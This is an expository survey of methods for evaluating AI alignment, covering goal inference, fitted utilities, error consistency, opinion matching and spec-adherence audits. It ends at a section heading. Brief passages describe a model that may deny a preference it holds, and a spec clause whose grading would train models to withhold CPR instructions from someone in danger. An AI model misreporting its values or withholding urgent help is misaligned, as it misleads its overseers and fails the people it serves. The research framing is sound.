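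The proof that opposite explanations are about equally simple requires only a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than empty ones. In support, they cite how much people's judgements of rationality vary and the long failure to find a simple theory of those judgements. They also consider measures of simplicity that count a program's running time, but these do not solve the problem.

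### What else an evaluator can use

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an evaluator needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the second driver. A stronger assumption can mislead an evaluator. For example, if people are assumed to be perfectly rational, a player who loses a chess game must have wanted to lose.

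Observing the system in more environments helps when the evaluator knows the planner, but it does not replace such assumptions, because the two opposite drivers would still make the same choices on a thousand other roads.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can reveal goals that the decision alone does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confident play that she would probably lose, she wants to flatter him. Examining a model's internals could provide similar evidence about an AI system's goals, although someone would first have to establish what each part of the model's calculation represents.

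Some AI systems' goals are easier to infer than people's because engineers wrote the planner. If a navigation program always returns the route with the highest score, the evaluator only has to infer the scores. A trained language model has no such written procedure.

### Which wrong assumptions cause large errors

In practice, an evaluator's assumptions about the chooser will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate use STARC distance to work out how far the inferred goal can then be from the true one. The first two rows of the table apply to an evaluator who assumes the Boltzmann rule.

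| What the evaluator gets wrong | Largest possible distance from the true goal |
|---|---|
| How reliably the chooser picks better actions (β) | 0 |
| The chooser acts on a slightly distorted version of her goal | the size of the distortion |
| The discount factor, by any amount | at least 0.5 |
| The effects of actions, by any amount | at least 0.5 |
| How often the chooser takes each action, by any amount | close to 1 |

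An error in β changes the scale of the inferred values but not their ranking. If the evaluator assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, the motorway seems to be worth 0.5 more than the coast road instead of 1, and every other difference halves too. This result covers only the amount of random error, so the chooser must still tend towards better actions, which the second driver in the earlier table does not.

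A small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse a preference. Suppose a driver can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. Arriving at the café is worth 5 to her and everything else is worth 0, so she stops there every day. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the evaluator assumes 0.91. The evaluator could then infer a reward of −905 for arriving at the café and 1,000 for leaving it, which fits her behaviour because −905 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 5. But a system that pursued these rewards on her behalf, using her real discount factor, would skip the café, because −905 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −5. If the evaluator had assumed 0.901, rewards about ten times as large would have produced the same reversal.

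Mistakes about the effects of actions can do similar damage. In an example from Skalse and Abate, when a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right, it goes straight, drifts up or drifts down with equal probability. One goal gives it 1 for every outcome. Another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each kind of drift, which also averages 1. Moving left earns the opposite rewards. With either goal, the robot tries to move right on this floor. An evaluator who thinks the floor is dry would conclude that the robot's goal rewards moving right, but a robot with the second goal would move left on a dry floor.

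The last row of the table is easiest to understand when someone is nearly indifferent between two options. If a driver takes the motorway 50.1% of the time, a tiny error in that figure can make it look as if she prefers the coast road. Excluding reward functions with small rewards doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make the rewards large without changing any choice.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions can break the guarantee even if most others cause no trouble. The café example needs two large rewards that almost cancel out. An evaluator could exclude such goals, but only with good reason to believe the true goal is not among them. Skalse and Abate also report an experimental study in which wrong assumptions about the chooser caused large errors and better assumptions reduced them. Better assumptions about discounting are hard to find, since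 published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. Most inverse methods also assume a constant discount factor, although much behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

### A driving test for goals

An evaluator may not need to know a system's exact goal if a few questions can show whether the system is acceptable. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test that a person could give to any system. They count a system as aligned, within a tolerance ε, if its regret under the person's reward function is at most ε from every starting state. Exact alignment means ε is 0.

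Suppose a passenger scores routes by safety, with a weight of 2, and speed, with a weight of 1. A route rated 3 for safety and 1 for speed scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. She makes three choices and prefers the first route each time.

| Choice | First route (safety, speed) | Second route (safety, speed) | Passenger's scores | A car agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 | 7 and 6 | 2 × safety weight > 3 × speed weight |
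| 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 8 and 7 | 3 × speed weight > safety weight |
| 3 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 12 and 11 | safety weight > speed weight |

A car that agrees on the first two choices must have a safety weight between 1.5 and 3 times its speed weight. It will then also agree on the third, so the test needs only two questions. The next table applies the test to five cars.

| Car's weights (safety, speed) | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Result |
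|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | agrees | agrees | pass |
| 1, 1 | disagrees | agrees | fail |
| 4, 1 | agrees | disagrees | fail |
| 3, 2 | indifferent | agrees | fail |
| 0, 0 | indifferent | indifferent | fail |

The first car passes even though its goal differs from the passenger's, because the difference affects none of the three choices. The last two cars fail because a car that is indifferent between routes might take the wrong one. This rule also excludes a goal that assigns 0 to everything, which would otherwise fit any behaviour.

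Brown and colleagues prove that a short test of this kind can guarantee exact alignment under certain conditions. The person must know their own reward function. The system must be rational, and its reward function must be a weighted sum of the same features the person uses, such as safety and speed, though the features themselves can be complicated. The evaluator must also be able to ask about the system's weights, its rewards, the values it expects, or its preferences between whole sequences of events. If the environment has a finite number of states and actions, each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives one inequality, and a standard calculation removes the redundant inequalities.

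The guarantee covers only the environment for which the evaluator wrote the test. On a new road, the passenger might choose between a route rated 1 for safety and 10 for speed and a second rated 5 for safety and 1 for speed. She would prefer the first by 12 to 11, but the car with weights 5 and 2 would prefer the second by 27 to 25. If an evaluator can design environments and see the system's entire policy in each, two environments are enough to check a rational system in every environment with the same states and reward function.

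Watching a system's actions is not enough for exact verification, because a system that takes the right action today may be choosing at random and could take a different one tomorrow. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three approximate tests based on actions. In simple simulated grids, the most accurate test followed whole routes chosen to reveal as much as possible about the goal. Questions about preferences gave perfect accuracy in the same grids. In one grid with a goal square, ordinary squares and water, two such questions were enough.

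In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person can write down a reward function, and instead built the test from a simulated person's preferences. The best tests classified every candidate goal correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. A pilot study using preferences from real people reached 72% accuracy.

### What a reward model has learned to reward

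Evaluators of language models can start with the reward model used in training, since it scores answers directly. SEAL, a method from 2024, measures what such a model rewards. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems* (2024), the researchers labelled the training data for features that developers do and do not want. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature raises the score, which they call its feature imprint. If honesty added 2 points to an answer's score and flattery added 1.5, the reward model would give a higher score to a flattering lie than to an unflattering answer that is neither honest nor dishonest, even though it rewards honesty more.

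SEAL also measures how often the reward model disagrees with the human preferences in its training data, and how its scores change when the researchers alter the answers. The disagreement rate was 26% in the parts of the data where language models used as labellers had also disagreed with people, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset. Many of the errors came from ambiguous examples, so the human standard may be partly at fault.

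### Utilities fitted to language models

A language model's choices provide more direct evidence of its goals than the reward model used to train it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

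They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated each utility as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If the researchers had fitted the utilities without asking about the first and third outcomes, they could use that pair to test the fit.

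Larger and more capable models were more coherent. Their choices were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices more accurately. Preference cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss. In the larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results.

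Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The evidence that the utilities fitted to the models' choices guide other behaviour is weaker. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest chose the outcome with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

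A system's preferences can be coherent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how GPT-4o would trade lives in one country for lives in another, and found that it weighted one life in Japan about the same as ten in the United States. They note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

An evaluator still needs a human standard to judge whether utilities match human values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reported that this reduced political bias. For each question, a language model played the roles of six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. A close match would show agreement with these simulated citizens, whose preferences may differ from those of real Americans.

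### Wording, order and roles

Fitted utilities are useful only if the answers do not depend on how the evaluator asks. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models gave the same answer, "A" or "B", even after the two outcomes swapped places. This behaviour was less common in larger models but did not disappear. The researchers argue that models answer this way when they are indifferent but have to choose. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices much better. This supports averaging, but averaging cannot distinguish an indifferent model from one whose habit of answering "A" hides a weak preference.

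Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording affects the utilities inferred from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked the questions in seven languages, varied the phrasing, labels and punctuation, and placed the question after long passages of software code. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that each model's overall ranking is stable. But a correlation across a long list can stay high even if a few comparisons reverse.

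Small shifts matter more for the figures about human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b.

If a is 1 for two countries and their values of b differ by 2.3, one life in the first is worth ten in the second. If rewording the question reduced the difference to 1.6, that life would be worth only five. An evaluator should therefore repeat this calculation for each wording rather than rely on the correlation for the whole list.

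The answers also depend on the role the model plays. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Utilities fitted to a model's default answers may therefore describe its usual role, and a different instruction could change them.

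### Whether a model pursues a goal at all

A model can state a preference and do little to act on it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal. According to the paper, earlier measures fail to separate goal-directedness from ability.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find the cheapest of ten train journeys. Separate tests show that it can look up and compare prices without error, yet it checks only three journeys and recommends the cheapest of those. A simple success rate would record a wrong answer but not the reason for it. Comparing the result with what the model could have achieved shows that it did not fully use its abilities.

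Such a measure depends on which goals the evaluator considers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that any behaviour is perfectly rational for a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. By that standard, a thermostat with a broken switch pursues its goal perfectly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), as its title suggests, examines the observer's part in such judgements. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving the model a specific goal, as in the train example, but the result then doesn't show which goals the model would pursue without being asked.

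## Comparing a system's decisions with people's

An evaluator can compare a system's decisions with people's decisions in the same cases without having to guess the system's goals. The standard is a record of human behaviour, such as the labels people gave to photographs or their answers to a survey. The simplest measure is how often the system and the people agree. But two good decision-makers agree most of the time even if they reach their decisions in completely different ways, because both are usually right.

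### Agreement beyond chance

To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a score called error consistency. It uses only whether each decision was right or wrong, so two deciders agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance alone produces

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

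The score is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the room left for it:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

The second formula is Cohen's kappa, which psychologists use to compare two people's ratings.

Suppose a person and a system label the same 100 photographs and each gets 90 right. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on about 81 photographs and both wrong on about one, so the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 90 photographs, they share five errors and each makes another five alone. The score is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. It would be 0 if they agreed only as often as expected, 1 if they shared all ten errors, and −0.11 if they shared none.

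Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. Different people's errors matched well beyond chance, and different networks' errors matched even more closely. On the line drawings and the mixed pictures, however, the networks' errors matched people's only about as much as chance would predict. On the line drawings, networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors.

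The maximum possible score is lower when accuracies differ. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Even if a network with 54% accuracy failed on every image that a typical person failed on, its extra errors would limit the score to 0.56. The score is also uninformative for deciders who are always right, because they have no errors to compare.

A low score is good evidence that two deciders work differently, but a high score is weaker evidence that they work alike. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different methods.

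### Which mistakes they make

Error consistency treats all shared errors alike. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. They compare the problem to marking an exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding.

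Their first measure, misclassification agreement, covers only the cases that both deciders got wrong, and applies kappa to the wrong answers they chose. Suppose a person and a system both fail on the same 20 photographs of bears, and each calls ten of them cats and ten of them books. Random answers in these proportions would match half the time. If 16 of the 20 match, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the person instead called all 20 cats and the system called all 20 books, the score would be 0, but error consistency would still be 1 if both classified all the other photographs correctly. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses misclassification agreement alongside error consistency for this reason.

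The second measure, class-level error similarity, compares the overall pattern of mistakes. For each true class, such as bears, it calculates the share of each decider's errors that went to each wrong answer, then the distance between the two sets of shares. These distances are averaged over the classes, with more weight for classes with more errors. If the average is d, the similarity is 1/(1 + d).

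Suppose a person calls ten bears books and ten other bears cats, and the system swaps the two labels. Misclassification agreement is then −1, but class-level similarity is 1. Class-level similarity is cruder but needs less data, since an evaluator can compute it from old tables of errors that don't identify individual photographs. Its scale is easy to misread. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, as in the longer version of the paper, *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024), d is at most 1, so even two deciders with nothing in common score at least 0.5.

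Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether systems that make similar mistakes also process information in similar ways. They ranked pairs of networks by each measure and by centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar two networks' internal activity is on the same inputs. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings on 17 datasets, 14 of distorted images and three of more natural images and videos.

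| Measure | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Class-level error similarity | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

All three measures usually predict internal similarity to some extent, and the oldest does so most reliably. Misclassification agreement did worst on a set of colour images where the networks were 98% accurate, so there were hardly any shared errors to compare. Class-level similarity did worst on videos of kitchen tasks, which the researchers attribute to very uneven class sizes.

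These correlations come only from pairs of networks, because the researchers had no data on people's internal processing, so they do not show that a network that makes human-like mistakes also processes images as people do. On the distorted images, for which the researchers had human answers, pairs of a person and a network were generally the least alike.

### Similarity judgements

Measures based on errors need correct answers, but many judgements, such as how similar a cow is to a goat, have none. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how people and systems relate a set of items to one another. The evaluator asks people and the system to rate the similarity of every pair of items, puts each set of ratings in a table, and correlates the two tables. The ratings below are invented.

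| Pair | Person's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| cow, goat | 90 | 95 |
| goat, apple | 40 | 20 |
| cow, apple | 30 | 10 |
| apple, phone | 15 | 50 |
| cow, phone | 10 | 4 |
| goat, phone | 5 | 2 |

The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the ratings, is 0.83. It would be 1 if the model had not rated "apple" and "phone" so highly, perhaps because of the company Apple. The table shows where the model and people disagree, and by how much.

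Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, used ratings from eight people for all 2,211 pairs of 67 words. They asked language models the same question, running each model 24 times, each time with a different name, such as "Ms. Olson", and averaged the ratings. GPT-4o's average correlated with the human average at 0.74, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for GPT-3.5. Leaving out the names raised GPT-4o's correlation to 0.76. With pictures instead of words, its highest correlation was 0.61.

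Correlations between pairs of the eight people ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, so GPT-4o's average matched the human average better than any two people matched each other. Averaging removes each person's peculiarities, which makes an average easier to match than an individual, so this result does not make GPT-4o more human than the participants. The highest correlation between a single model run and a single person was 0.63. GPT-4o's 24 runs also varied much less than the eight people did, and no model both matched the human average closely and varied about as much as the people did.

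The threshold for a good score depends on whether the evaluator compares averages or individuals. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to 240 sentences containing language such as idioms and slang. It uses the consistency of people's own judgements as the upper bound for a model's score.

### Matching a spread of opinion

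Variation between people matters even more in opinion surveys, where the standard is the share of people who gave each answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, calculates these shares using the survey's demographic weights. For example, if young adults make up 20% of respondents but 40% of the population, each of their answers counts double. The evaluator still has to choose which population to survey.

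Two distances between answer distributions are common. Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make them equal, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale each answer has to move. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it for scales of agreement, since moving from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count as a smaller change than moving to "strongly disagree".

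The next table compares four invented models with a population on one question. The first four columns give the percentage for each answer, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 25 | 20 | 10 | | |
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
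| Model C | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Model D | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Model A always gives the most popular answer, so it would score perfectly on a test of whether models match the largest group. Yet its answers are further from the population's distribution than those of model D, which answers at random. Model B's most common answer differs from the population's, but its overall distribution is much closer. Models B and C have the same total variation distance from the population, but model C shifts its answers three steps along the scale instead of one.

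A single distance can also hide the kind of error. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats the answers of people and models as normal distributions and splits the squared distance between them into a part for the difference in averages and a part for the difference in spread. For a single scale, this is

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Suppose people average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A model that averages 6.5 with the same standard deviation is at a distance of 1.5 from them because its average is shifted. A model that averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 is at the same distance because it leaves out people with unusual views.

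### How current models score

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic games, and tested 45 models. Their score compares a model with a guess that gives every answer the same probability:

score = 100 × (1 − model's total variation distance ÷ guess's total variation distance).

A perfect match scores 100 and the guess scores 0. In the table above, model B would score 25 and model A −175. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the guess's average distance over a whole dataset, because its distance is zero on any question where people split evenly.

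The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores on questions where people mostly agree but lowered them where people are divided.

How closely a model matches people depends heavily on what the evaluator asks it to do. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave models 59 questions about the economy from an American survey. In one task, a model predicted the percentage of people who chose each answer. In the other, it answered repeatedly as if it were a participant, and the researchers counted the answers. They tested three open models before and after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The table gives average total variation distances, where lower values mean a closer match.

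| | Predicting the percentages | Answering as a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Three models before assistant training | 0.223 to 0.278 | 0.248 to 0.274 |
| The same models after it | 0.185 to 0.285 | 0.372 to 0.458 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |
| Equal percentages for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Assistant training improved the predictions of two of the three models but made all three much worse at answering as participants. Afterwards, their answers as participants were further from public opinion than an equal split across the answer options would have been, largely because the models kept giving similar answers. They also made the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as large as they really were.

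Claude Opus 4.6's error corresponds to a score of about 48 under the SimBench formula. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 40.8 because the questions are different, and it measures only how well the model predicts opinion. We don't know whether the most capable models give equally narrow answers when they answer as participants, because their developers have not released the versions from before assistant training.

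The survey data dates from 2019, so some of the measured error may reflect changes in public opinion. The results also depended on another language model, which sorted the participants' free-text answers into the survey's categories. Its agreement with a human expert had a kappa of 0.66, well above chance but far from perfect.

### Consistency across repeated answers

A system can give different answers to the same question. Norhashim and Hahn (2024), in *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose counting a model as aligned on a question only if it gives the approved answer nearly every time. They used 12,000 short moral stories written by members of the public. In one, Josh arrives to drive Penelope to work but doesn't see her outside her house, and he can either wait or leave without her. They asked GPT-3.5 whether it agreed that waiting was more moral, and repeated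 each question 100 times.

| GPT-3.5 gave the approved answer | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| all 100 times | 69.1% |
| 95 to 99 times | 12.7% |
| 50 to 94 times | 7.3% |

A majority rule would put alignment at 89.1%, while Norhashim and Hahn's rule, which requires at least 95 of 100 answers to be approved, gives 81.8%. The difference matters to anyone who will ask the model a question only once. Even 100 identical answers don't prove that a model is reliable, because a model that gives the wrong answer once in a thousand times would still have about a 90% chance of passing all 100 trials.

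The test's design also makes a high score easier to get. The template always lists the approved action first and asks whether it is the more moral one, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Swapping the order in half the trials would show whether a program does this.

Some of the failures are hard to count against the model. For example, GPT-3.5 consistently rejected the norms "It's good to go out and socialize" and "It's good to surprise people for their birthdays", which many kind people would also reject. Norhashim and Hahn acknowledge that the stories mainly reflect the views of white, educated Americans. They also suggest that the model might have uses in transport because it consistently agreed with a norm against reckless driving. That goes too far, because choosing the better of two described actions is a different skill from driving.

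Rewarding a model for consistency conflicts with rewarding it for matching the spread of human opinion. If 55% of people would wait for Penelope and 45% would leave, a model that gives the two answers in those proportions matches public opinion perfectly but fails the 95% rule. A model that always recommends waiting passes the rule, but its total variation distance from public opinion is 0.45. Consistency is the better test for an assistant that gives advice, while a model that stands in for survey participants is better tested on how closely it matches the spread.

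### People as a flawed standard

Systems score best on all these measures when they behave as people do, but people are often wrong. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) compared 63 people with neural networks at reading charts. In one test, the people's average error was 0.056 and the networks' was 0.013, so the networks would have had to make errors about four times as large to match the people.

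SimBench has a similar problem, because some of its questions are factual and the target is people's answers, right or wrong. If 30% of people give the right answer, a model that always gives it is at a distance of 0.7 from them. That distance is a sensible penalty if the model is meant to simulate the public, but a poor measure of whether anyone should rely on it.

Bias is harder to detect than a factual mistake. Suppose doctors prescribe strong painkillers to 60% of men and 45% of women with the same injury. A system that reproduces both figures gets a perfect score for matching the doctors and repeats the unequal treatment. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls the distribution of people's answers the "ground truth distribution of human values". But some survey answers may come from prejudice or a misunderstanding of the question.

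Xu and colleagues argue that models better aligned with people are inherently more trustworthy, and suggest using their measures in training to make models more human-like. The argument has some merit, because people can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a system that confuses bears with cats than one that confuses bears with books.

Yet human-like errors make human supervision less effective. Suppose a person checks the system from the first example, and the person and the system are each wrong on 10 photographs out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about one photograph, and the person can catch the system's other nine errors. At an error consistency of 0.44, both are wrong on five, and the person can catch the other five. At an error consistency of 1, both are wrong on the same ten, and the person catches none. Low error consistency may therefore be safer for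 a system under human supervision, as long as the system's accuracy is high.

One reply is that the standard need not be ordinary behaviour. Ogg and colleagues suggest aligning models with experts in a particular field. An evaluator could also use considered judgements, which people reach after seeing the evidence and having time to discuss it. Either standard would remove many careless mistakes, and the same formulas would still work. However, experts can share a bias, as the doctors in the painkiller example do.

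The main requirement is people's time. At ten seconds per pair, one person needs about six hours to rate 2,211 pairs of words. Doubling the list to 134 words would make 8,911 pairs, which would take about 25 hours. Ogg and colleagues had ratings from only eight people. A specialist's time also costs far more than a volunteer's.

Small panels also make the standard less precise. If four of eight experts approve of a decision, the share of all such experts who approve could plausibly be from 16% to 84%. If 500 of 1,000 approve, the range is about 47% to 53%. Eight experts may be enough when they all agree, but they are too few to show how opinion divides on a contested question.

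## Grading responses against a written specification

Experts can judge only a limited number of decisions one by one. If people write a specification of how a system should behave, an evaluator can check thousands of responses against it.

### Misalignment relative to ability

An early definition of misalignment for language models relied on what the user wanted, not on a written specification. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2021 in their paper on Codex, a model that writes software. They counted a model as misaligned if it gave response B when the user would have preferred A, provided that it was capable of giving A and could tell when users want A and when they want B.

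When a model adds buggy code to a programmer's already buggy file, the response counts as misaligned if the model can write working code in a clean copy of the file and can recognise that the programmer wants working code. A model that cannot write working code anywhere is only incompetent. Like Christiano's definition, this one separates motive from competence, but it relies on what the model can be shown to do, so evaluators don't have to decide what it is trying to do.

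Evidence of ability can come from a reworded prompt, a small amount of extra training, or success at a second task that seems to require the same skill. Success at a second task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have succeeded without the skill.

A plan from November 2021 described how paid labellers could use the definition to measure how often models fail. Researchers would first list what the models of the day could do, such as spell almost perfectly, keep to a requested number of sentences and say "I don't know", and what they could not do, such as multiply long numbers without writing out the steps or keep track of many characters in a story. Labellers would then look for obvious failures, such as an unprompted insult or a false answer to a question that the model answers correctly in another context. Another sign of failure is that the model does much better when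 the request is reworded in a way that would not help a person.

Many responses would be neither clearly aligned nor clearly misaligned, so the labellers would report a range. If they judged 60 of 1,000 responses clearly misaligned, 700 clearly aligned and 240 unclear, they would put the misalignment rate between 6% and 30%. The plan's author hoped better instructions would shrink the unclear group until a developer could guarantee, for example, that fewer than 2% of outputs were obviously misaligned.

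Even then, the author thought a good score would be neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dangerous AI. A developer could probably get one without learning how to detect deception or supervise systems more capable than people. The rate also does not measure how much harm each failure causes.

The score depends on the model's ability as well as its mistakes. Suppose an old model makes 200 errors in 1,000 responses and could have avoided 20 of them, while its successor makes 100 errors and could have avoided 60. The successor makes half as many mistakes, but its misalignment rate rises from 2% to 6%. This makes sense as a measure of whether a model does its best for the user, but it is confusing for a user who only wants fewer mistakes.

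Labellers also have to weigh everything the user wants. All else being equal, a programmer prefers working code to buggy code, but may also want the code to be short and readable. A fault in one respect does not prove that the model could have written something better overall.

### From a document to a rate

Tests against a written document usually count every response that breaks the standard, whether or not the model could have complied. This is simpler, and a bad response does the same damage whatever caused it. However, the score then doesn't show whether the model was able to comply. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that a low score may show only that a behaviour is hard to instil, not that the developer made little effort.

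The document is usually a model specification, in which a developer publishes how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The evaluator turns it into an adherence rate, the share of tested responses that comply, in five steps:

1. Split the document into clauses that someone can test separately, such as OpenAI's instruction to be "rationally optimistic".
2. Write conversations that put each clause under some strain. For this clause, a student who has failed an exam might ask for encouragement.
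3. Collect the model's responses.
4. Have people or a judge model, a language model used for grading, compare each response with the clause.
5. Divide the number of compliant responses by the number tested.

In the student's case, GPT-4.1 broke the clause by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied by offering more balanced encouragement. Both responses were friendly, so a general test of politeness could easily have missed the difference.

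### Three-way consistency

This example comes from *SpecEval*, which applied the procedure to 16 models from six developers, using 2,360 prompts. For each clause, GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios, turned them into prompts, answered them, and graded the results from 1 to 5 to guide the next round. The researchers kept 20 prompts per clause, spread evenly across the grades, and checked a small random sample by hand. In the audit itself, they gave the judge the clause with examples of good and bad responses, and it returned a verdict of true or false.

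The main result is what the researchers call three-way consistency. They tested a developer's model against the developer's own specification, with that same model as the judge. They consider a high score the minimum to expect, since the developer controls the specification, the model and the judge.

| Developer | Document | Clauses | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
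| OpenAI | Model Spec (2025) | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | rules for Sparrow (2022) | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

A failure means there is a fault in the response, the judge's reading or the clause. A model that correctly marks its own response as a violation can recognise what the clause requires, at least when grading. This partly meets the second condition of the 2021 definition, though it does not prove that the model could have written a better response.

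The scores are less useful for ranking the three companies, because each model was graded against a different document and a company with easier clauses would score higher. Google's 0.64 is especially hard to interpret. Its document was a set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier dialogue system, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models. The choice of prompts may also have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately included prompts on which GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they tested, had already received low grades. All the models in the audit are now old.

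Results for single clauses are more useful than overall rates for deciding what to fix. Under OpenAI's document, refusals should be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. OpenAI's models did well on this clause. Anthropic's models complied with the document better overall but did poorly here, because their refusals were often long and could sound judgemental. The overall rates would not show a buyer this difference, or show OpenAI that GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice, the kind a licensed professional would give.

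### When CPR counts as a violation

Almost every model scored badly on OpenAI's clause about imminent harm, although the judges' explanations showed that the models do pay attention to people in danger.

Under the clause, the assistant should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. It should also disclaim expertise, suggest safety precautions and give only generic advice, without detailing what the advice is for. In one test, the models explained how to perform CPR, which would have prevented the harm, but the judges marked them as non-compliant because the explanation went beyond generic advice.

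*SpecEval* attributes the problem to both the wording of the clause and judges that followed it too narrowly. It is hard to say which contributed more, since the clause does ask for generic advice. A human lifeguard would know which half of the clause to ignore, but only from understanding the clause's purpose.

If all 20 prompts for one bad clause were wrongly marked as failures, the adherence rate over 920 prompts would fall by only 2.2 percentage points. The clause could do more damage in training, because developers increasingly use written statements of this kind to produce reward signals. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to withhold CPR instructions, and its adherence rate would rise as a result.

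### OpenAI's own test

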